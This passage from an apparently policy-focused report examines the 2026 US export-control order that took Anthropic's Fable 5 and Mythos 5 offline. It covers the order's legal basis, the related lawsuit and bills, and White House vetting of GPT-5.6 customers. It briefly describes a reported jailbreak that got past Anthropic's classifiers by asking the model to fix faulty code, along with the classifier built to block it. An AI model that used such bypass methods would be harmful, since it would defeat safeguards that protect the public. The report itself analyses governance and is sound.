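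The White House said it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this telecom company, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the telecom company's access without any threat. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On June 13 Albergotti (2026) reported, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

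This report relies on one unnamed source, who may have been describing the older suspicion about the telecom company. It fits the reason Lutnick gave in his letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. But the letter is weak evidence of what he was actually thinking, because he gave no supporting facts and the regulation required him to give that reason.

Most likely, officials had lost confidence in Anthropic's choice of partners and had already considered export controls when Amazon's warning gave them an urgent reason to act. The letter they sent covered both models.

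### The dispute with the Pentagon

Many observers suspected a different motive. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. They then fell out because the department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. The government had never before applied that label to an American business.

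When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" showed why his department had been right to remove the company (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, told his followers he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security caution, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

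The Pentagon's action rested on two legal designations, and courts have since ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping the models in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

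The California ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation, because the court found that the Pentagon, under the same administration, had punished Anthropic only months earlier. But the June order came from Commerce, after pressure from the Treasury and the NSA, and both Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. Relations between the White House and Anthropic had also improved in the spring, and officials had approved most of the Mythos partners. Within two weeks, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request, which a grudge against Anthropic would not easily explain.

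The Pentagon dispute probably contributed indirectly to the order. An official told Axios that some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt that it had let them down. With little trust on either side, the government took only a day to issue a federal order over a technical disagreement that engineers could have settled with a week of testing.

### What Anthropic changed

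When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users on June 26, neither he nor Anthropic explained how the company had met the government's concerns. Four days later, Anthropic said the main technical change was a new classifier, which it had worked with the government to train and which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

Anthropic's classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this margin is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category. The new classifier closed that gap but raised more false alarms, so programmers' routine coding and debugging requests went to the weaker model more often.

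The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards before the order ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes CAISI's view, it supports lifting the order but makes imposing it harder to defend, because the old safeguards were in place on June 12.

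The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not measure resistance to jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic continued to say that no model could be fully resistant to jailbreaks. The government had therefore dropped its reported demand for guardrails that could not fail, and accepted a fix for the known problem and promises about future ones.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four measures:

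- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily others can find the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first two parts of the scale. It might have scored high on the fourth, because asking a model to fix faulty code requires no special knowledge. If both sides had used the scale, they could still have disagreed about the total, but they would have known on June 12 which part they disagreed about. The scale does not bind the government, and Anthropic did not propose a score at which officials should order a model offline.

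### The powers Commerce kept

Lutnick attached conditions to both of his later letters. On June 26 he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The June 30 letter was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

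Anthropic separately offered the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. The executive order of June 2 had made such cooperation voluntary, but for Anthropic it was now tied to the government's decision to let it sell its best product.

Four members of the House, from both parties, had meanwhile written to Lutnick to find out what standard the department was applying. In their June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked who had evaluated the models, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested those models too. They also asked what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to have the order lifted, and who would decide.

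At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said the task belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to review an is-informed letter. The order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, but it did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

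Skipping that review saved time, but it also removed a chance to ask why a problem with Fable 5 required action against Mythos 5, or whether other models could do the same things. Three days of review would have left Fable 5 online over a weekend. Whether that was too great a risk depends on how bad the jailbreak was, which the government had not shown.

A committee member asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

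## Whether the law allowed the order, and the bills that would change it

The tool Kessler had in mind rests on two provisions that Lutnick cited in his June 12 letter: section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence. It is doubtful that either provision allowed him to cut off hosted access for every foreign user. No court has decided the question.

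Outside lawyers had to guess at the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Just Security wrote that Commerce had probably used its power over activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction, as it had in letters to chip companies. Lutnick had instead relied partly on the emerging-technology power, which Commerce had never used before, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters.

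### The power over emerging technologies

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code works in two stages. First, several departments together identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed each technology and whether export controls would keep it from spreading, and allow time for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on those technologies. He may use "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export needs a license.

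The government's best argument is that this describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. An interim control would also be of little use in an emergency if Commerce had to finish a public consultation first.

But the Secretary may impose controls, even interim ones, only on technology that the first stage has identified. Four Members of Congress asked Lutnick in June whether Commerce had followed that process for Anthropic's models. Kessler testified that the letter needed no review by other departments, S&P Global reported, which suggests that Commerce had not followed it. Even if he was right about the letter, reviewing an export is a different task from identifying a technology.

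Congress also expected these controls to become international. The Secretary of State must propose each identified technology for the control lists that groups of exporting countries share. If a group has not added it after three years, the US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control anyway. Lutnick's order ended after 18 days, long before any such decision.

### The power over military intelligence

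Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a foreign military-intelligence user or use. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists the countries covered as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few others, including Iran and North Korea.

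The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence *end user* is an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. China's civilian intelligence service does not fit that description, and BIS covers such agencies in a different section. A military-intelligence *end use* means developing, operating or maintaining weapons and other military items in support of such a body. Searching a hospital's software for flaws would probably not qualify. But the regulation would still apply if the GRU did the searching, because it covers items destined for either a listed user or a listed use.

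The government had to show only a risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave such a finding some basis in the public record. But Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review notes. He also mentioned neither cybersecurity nor the Amazon chief executive's meeting with officials, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

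### Whether a model is "technology"

Under ECRA, technology is information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and the EAR use the word "required" instead of "necessary". The blueprint for a jet engine is technology because an engineer needs it to build the engine. Lutnick did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Fable 5. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

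The government can reply that weights are information and that nobody can run the model without them. BIS took this view in the Diffusion Rule, which put weights in the part of the Commerce Control List reserved for technology. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the entry for weights was still in the regulations on June 12, 2026. Harvard Law Review considers this route unlikely because it treats the rule as already rescinded, but Lutnick could have cited the entry if Fable 5's training had passed 10^26 operations. Citing the entry would have been awkward, since his own department had stopped enforcing it, and it would not have applied to customers who never receive the weights.

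Whether a model counts as technology or software matters mainly for the first of Lutnick's two grounds, section 4817, which covers only technology. The second, section 744.22(b), covers any item subject to the EAR, including software. If a court decided that a model was software, the order would rest only on section 744.22(b).

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic had let the public use the model but had not given anyone a copy to pass on. The government would probably win this part of the dispute, at least on the weights.

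### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick required a license to send the model out of the United States or release it to a foreign national. If access to the model counts as sending or releasing it, the order covers a customer who only types prompts.

BIS had advised otherwise in its opinions of 2009 and 2014, described earlier. In another opinion, from January 2011, BIS did not consider a cloud provider to be exporting its customers' data to its foreign IT staff (Nixon Peabody, 2011). This opinion helps Anthropic less than the other two do, because the weights its foreign engineers work with belong to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry rely on all three opinions, and BIS still has them on its website.

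The government can try to argue that the opinions apply only to their own facts. In 2009 BIS answered a company that rented out computing power and could not see what its customers ran. Anthropic supplies the model itself and can see what users ask. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations. The 2014 opinion is harder to distinguish from Anthropic's case because BIS was considering a seller's own application.

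Distillation is a better argument for the government, because access to a model could gradually give away some of what its weights would give away at once. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distill its models.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. That comparison works only for users inside the country, because sending object code abroad can be an export. For users abroad, a simpler answer is that someone who distills a model trains a new one and never receives Anthropic's. Distillation also takes a massive number of queries, so it might justify requiring a license for bulk use but is a poor reason to require one for a single question.

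Rozenshtein raised the possibility that Commerce could treat dangerous answers as technology, for instance if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. An order based on the theory would have had to specify which kinds of answers needed a license.

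In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's practical case for stopping the deemed export first and settling the technical merits later. This approach is reasonable in an emergency, but it assumes that there was a deemed export.

Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take its passage as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. The bill's Senate sponsors argued only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

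BIS's later rule, from November 2026, is more telling because it did not directly regulate access to rented chips. BIS could have done so if it had been confident that remote access was an export.

Commerce did have a narrower way to restrict services. Under ECRA it can also control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, a power that BIS added to its rules in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS had explained in the 2009 opinion how such a power applies to cloud services. A cloud service outside the EAR still needs a license if the provider knows that the service will directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons, and awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge.

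By the same reasoning, Commerce could have barred Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, without having to treat a prompt as an export. But a rule that covers only knowing service does little against a GRU officer who uses a front company, and it would not have taken Fable 5 off the market.

### From a few named countries to the whole world

Section 744.22 covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it to require a license for every country. The government's best argument is that buyers from the listed countries can get access through other countries. The regulation covers a Russian military-intelligence body "wherever located", and the GRU could open an account through a company in Cyprus. If Anthropic could not tell such a customer from an ordinary one, the risk existed everywhere. The Diffusion Rule had also already set a worldwide license requirement for model weights.

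The Diffusion Rule, however, had exceptions for allies and for most foreign staff, and BIS adopted it as a general rule. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to restrict "specific exports", and every transfer to every foreign person is hard to describe that way. Section 4817 also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, but the June 12 order treated all foreign persons alike, whatever their country or occupation.

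The default policy for applications makes the mismatch worse. BIS reviews any application under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That is appropriate for a sale to the GRU, but under this order a hospital in Toronto would have faced the same presumption. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent".

The order had its strongest legal basis where it stopped Anthropic's foreign engineers from handling the weights, though even there it was very broad. Its legal basis was weakest where it covered customers who only sent prompts, and that part took both models offline. When Lutnick eased the order, he kept the theory that giving users access could require an export license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that his letter of June 26 exempted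 approved users from licenses for exports "including deemed exports and reexports". The exemption presupposes that giving those users access would otherwise require a license.

Commerce could have used a more conventional method. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS would have had to publish the technical characteristics that concerned it, so other developers could have checked their own models against them.

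### The Legion lawsuit and the limits on judicial review

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

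Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". To protect the free exchange of information, Congress bars the President from using emergency sanctions powers to restrict such materials. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the EAR lack, but Congress wrote the same exception into section 4817, so it applies to one of Lutnick's two grounds. One weakness in the argument is that the exception in sanctions law protects material that already exists, while a model composes its answers on request.

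The court never ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, according to Legion's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce's legal theory therefore remains untested, and the department can use it again. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get companies a faster and better result than suing. That is sound advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts will never decide what the law allows.

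Even if Legion had continued, it could not have used the Administrative Procedure Act to make the best factual criticisms of the order, which are that Amazon's finding was trivial and that Commerce had ignored other models that could do the same things. The act normally lets people harmed by a federal agency ask a court to overturn its decision as arbitrary. But in section 4821 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted almost everything done under ECRA from the main parts of the act, including those on judicial review.

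Legion could still argue that Lutnick exceeded the powers Congress gave him or violated the Constitution. Courts can hear such claims even when the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply, but they usually require a clear violation. The failure to follow the identification process might qualify, because the text of the statute requires that process. A misreading of "release" might not, because the meaning of that term is more open to dispute. The order could therefore survive in court even if it rests on a mistaken reading of the law.

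The recipient's only other option is to disobey the letter and contest the fine. Section 4821 makes an exception for civil penalties, which require a formal hearing. But Lutnick had also threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, so few executives would do this.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In August 2026, five senators asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to use against AI models. In their letter, published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), they also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to release. The senators concluded that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

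The Remote Access Security Act had advanced furthest of the proposals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. As of July 30, the new version was still awaiting a Senate vote, though Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

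The bill's sponsors are mainly targeting Chinese companies that rent advanced chips over the internet, but the House text covers any foreign person who uses a network to reach an item subject to US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. That would include hosted models if the models themselves are subject to US jurisdiction. As Freshfields describes it, the text would also cover a Canadian in San Francisco who uses such a model on a server in Virginia.

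Under the House bill, BIS could require a license after a determination that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to US security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. This standard is low and not tied to particular countries, so the bill would remove two of the main legal objections to the June order. It would do little about the lack of an appeal, because it amends ECRA, whose exemption from ordinary judicial review would presumably cover the new power too.

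The Senate text is narrower. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, an online summary of the bill, describes it as limited to items on the Commerce Control List that foreign users reach through rented cloud infrastructure. Fable 5 would probably fall outside it on both counts, because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights and a customer who sends prompts to a finished model is not renting infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends broadening the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure. Whether the act applies to AI models at all could therefore depend on which text Congress adopts.

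### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic drafted a bill that would make it much harder for the government to block a model. The government would have to persuade a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026.

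On the public evidence, Commerce could not have met that standard with Amazon's finding. The requirement would have forced officials to explain the danger to a judge, which they never did in June. But a model might make attacks much easier even when no particular attack is imminent, and the government could not act until the danger was close. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that it did not require outside evaluators of models to be licensed. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate passage that would have overridden some state laws.

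Amodei's proposals would give the government more power than his company's draft would. In an essay published shortly before the June order, he called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Officials could block a model if the tests showed "unacceptable risks", according to Rozenshtein. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

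In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to stop risky training before a model is finished. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept evaluators inside their companies. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

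| | Who could block a model | What they would have to show | How a company could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, as Commerce used it in June | Commerce, by letter | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A court claim that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | BIS, for foreign users only | That use of the item could pose a serious risk to security or foreign policy | Probably the same limited claims |
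| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | By opposing the request in court |
| Amodei's proposals | The government | In the June version, unacceptable risks in light of outside testing | Through safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions |

The first two rows concern foreign access, and the last two concern whether a model is safe for anyone to use. In June, officials were worried about the safety of Fable 5's safeguards, but they used a law written to control foreign access. With a power to block unsafe models directly, Commerce would not have had to call a prompt an export. Officials would also have had to defend their judgment of the jailbreak, which was the weakest part of their case.

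## GPT-5.6 and government approval of who gets new models

In June 2026, while Commerce was using a doubtful reading of export law to keep Anthropic's models offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Because this was only a request, officials did not have to cite any statute or show that using a hosted model is an export. The request built on limits that AI companies had already begun to set for themselves.

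### Project Glasswing and the first White House objection

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it named its launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It was discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials at the time, but the government had no list of approved users.

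Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that, despite these limits, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. They also report that by the end of April officials had told Anthropic they opposed its plan to give roughly 70 more organizations access.

The reported reason was concern about computing power rather than foreign spies. Officials worried that Anthropic didn't have enough to serve more users without affecting the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). So the government was already a customer with its own interest in who else got the model. It was still a customer in August, by which time the NSA was using versions of Mythos under a special arrangement, Defense One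 (2026) reported, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was still in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

The objection seems to have delayed the expansion without shrinking it. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An organization that Anthropic left out could at least compare itself with that description.

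### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Its official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer would be able to:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
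2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The NSA director consults other officials, then decides which models are covered based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it helped people make biological weapons.

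The third step, which gave officials a say in who the first customers would be, was new. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in the spring of 2026, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last or specify when everyone else should get the model. A developer that gave the government a finished model on September 1 and used the full window could supply its partners on October 1.

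An earlier draft had set the window at 90 days. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He may be right about the 30 days, since developers spend weeks testing a model before launch anyway. But his argument doesn't cover the partner stage, which is what delayed GPT-5.6.

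The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use that section to impose such a requirement, but the order does not ban them from imposing one under other laws, and another clause preserves whatever powers they have under those laws. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export control law, so it did not violate the order.

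Under its final clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the government took 60 days to complete a review instead of 30, the developer could complain or stop cooperating but could not sue under the order.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The framework did not yet exist in late June, when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one that handles cybersecurity and one that handles science policy, asked the company to start with a small set of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

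A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also found that Sol could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk.

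OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

OpenAI's public statement on June 26 was milder. It described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is different from needing the government's approval. OpenAI's comments to reporters that day were closer to Altman's version. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the government first had to clear customers. In the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent the government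 a list and got feedback on it, but could not share how officials decided.

Officials had approved roughly 20 customers by then, and OpenAI did not name any of them, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

OpenAI complied but objected to this process becoming the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company had agreed because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

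That judgment proved correct. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released all three versions to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had good reason to praise the officials, since they would also review his next model. Axios does not report what the changes were, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

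Foreign customers got access in stages. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week. On July 7 it announced that it was expanding the preview globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The model went on general sale two days later. Unlike the order against Anthropic, which divided users by nationality, this request divided them by organization, so most Americans had to wait too.

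### The unpublished framework and the trusted-partner list

Officials soon took a similar role in programs the companies had been running themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes a July 17 CNBC report that Anthropic now needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners, and that OpenAI needed it for Daybreak, a similar program. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

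In early August the administration completed the framework for covered models that the June order had called for, but chose not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes some of its contents. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release.

This leaves a large gap if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from foreign rivals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Chinese developers have no reason to ask Washington for a review, and a hacker abroad can download a Chinese open model while the government holds back an American closed one. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy answered that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese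 models and that the government was handling limits on their use separately. That is a fair defense, but it also means the framework restrains only the American companies that choose to take part.

According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large AI companies have read the review rules, but most open-source developers have not. Companies that know the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them, while a smaller competitor may not even know whether its model is covered. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the rules.

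There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret. If it were public, developers could train a model to fail the test questions, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. It is much harder to see why the government should hide its deadlines, each side's obligations, or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner.

Those conditions matter because trusted partners get the most advanced models before the public does. A bank can use such a model to repair its software before attackers have a comparable one, and gets a head start on its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though companies did not understand how the program worked.

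*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example in which the administration accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, rejects its Democratic counterpart, and tells nobody. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did, as long as the criteria and the list of trusted partners are secret.

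### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps amount to licensing, because officials set the standards, choose the early users and influence the release date. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also told Fortune that an "informal" licensing regime had existed in the United States since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who is co-sponsoring a bipartisan AI bill, objected that appointees were deciding access company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

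The White House denies that it approves model releases. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right about the law. OpenAI needed no license for GPT-5.6 and could have released it to everyone on June 26 without violating the executive order. But OpenAI also had to consider how the government might respond. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced Anthropic's models off the market after Anthropic declined a request to take them down. Digital Today reported in June that the White House had no plans to extend those controls to other companies, but an official blamed them on Anthropic's refusal, which would have given little reassurance to another company considering a refusal. Kessler's remark to Congress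 in July about the tools available to his agency made the threat almost explicit.

Fear of an export order does not explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Companies also have their own reasons to test a dangerous model with a few customers first. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview in April without being asked. The threat probably mattered most in getting OpenAI to accept government approval of individual customers, which it openly disliked.

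The Center for American Progress, one of the critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, along with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It objects that the present system controls who may sell what and when, as licensing does, but gives applicants none of the usual protections.

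The best evidence for the critics came in December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the NSA's part in this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the White House's July statement does not describe what it does, since officials who can reject a model are in effect giving permission to the others. But VandeHei does not name the models, their developers or the dates, or explain what "rejected" meant in practice. It could mean anything from a blocked launch to a request for another week of tests.

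### Later models and foreign governments

Little else is public about how officials handled models after GPT-5.6. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded verification program that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. It covers Mythos 5.1 and future models, and Glasswing members move into one of the three levels. The program looks like a partial return to company-run access, with a publicly visible application process. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the government still has to approve the names.

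The position of foreign governments is even less clear. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. The answer could affect safety testing as well as diplomacy. If the framework's security terms ruled out trials like the one Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Fable 5 before its launch, developers would lose a capable tester. Allied governments that want early access have no published procedure for requesting it.

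### The request to pause cryptography research

In the most recent case, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Such a request goes well beyond limiting a release. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the original New York Times story of December 3, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

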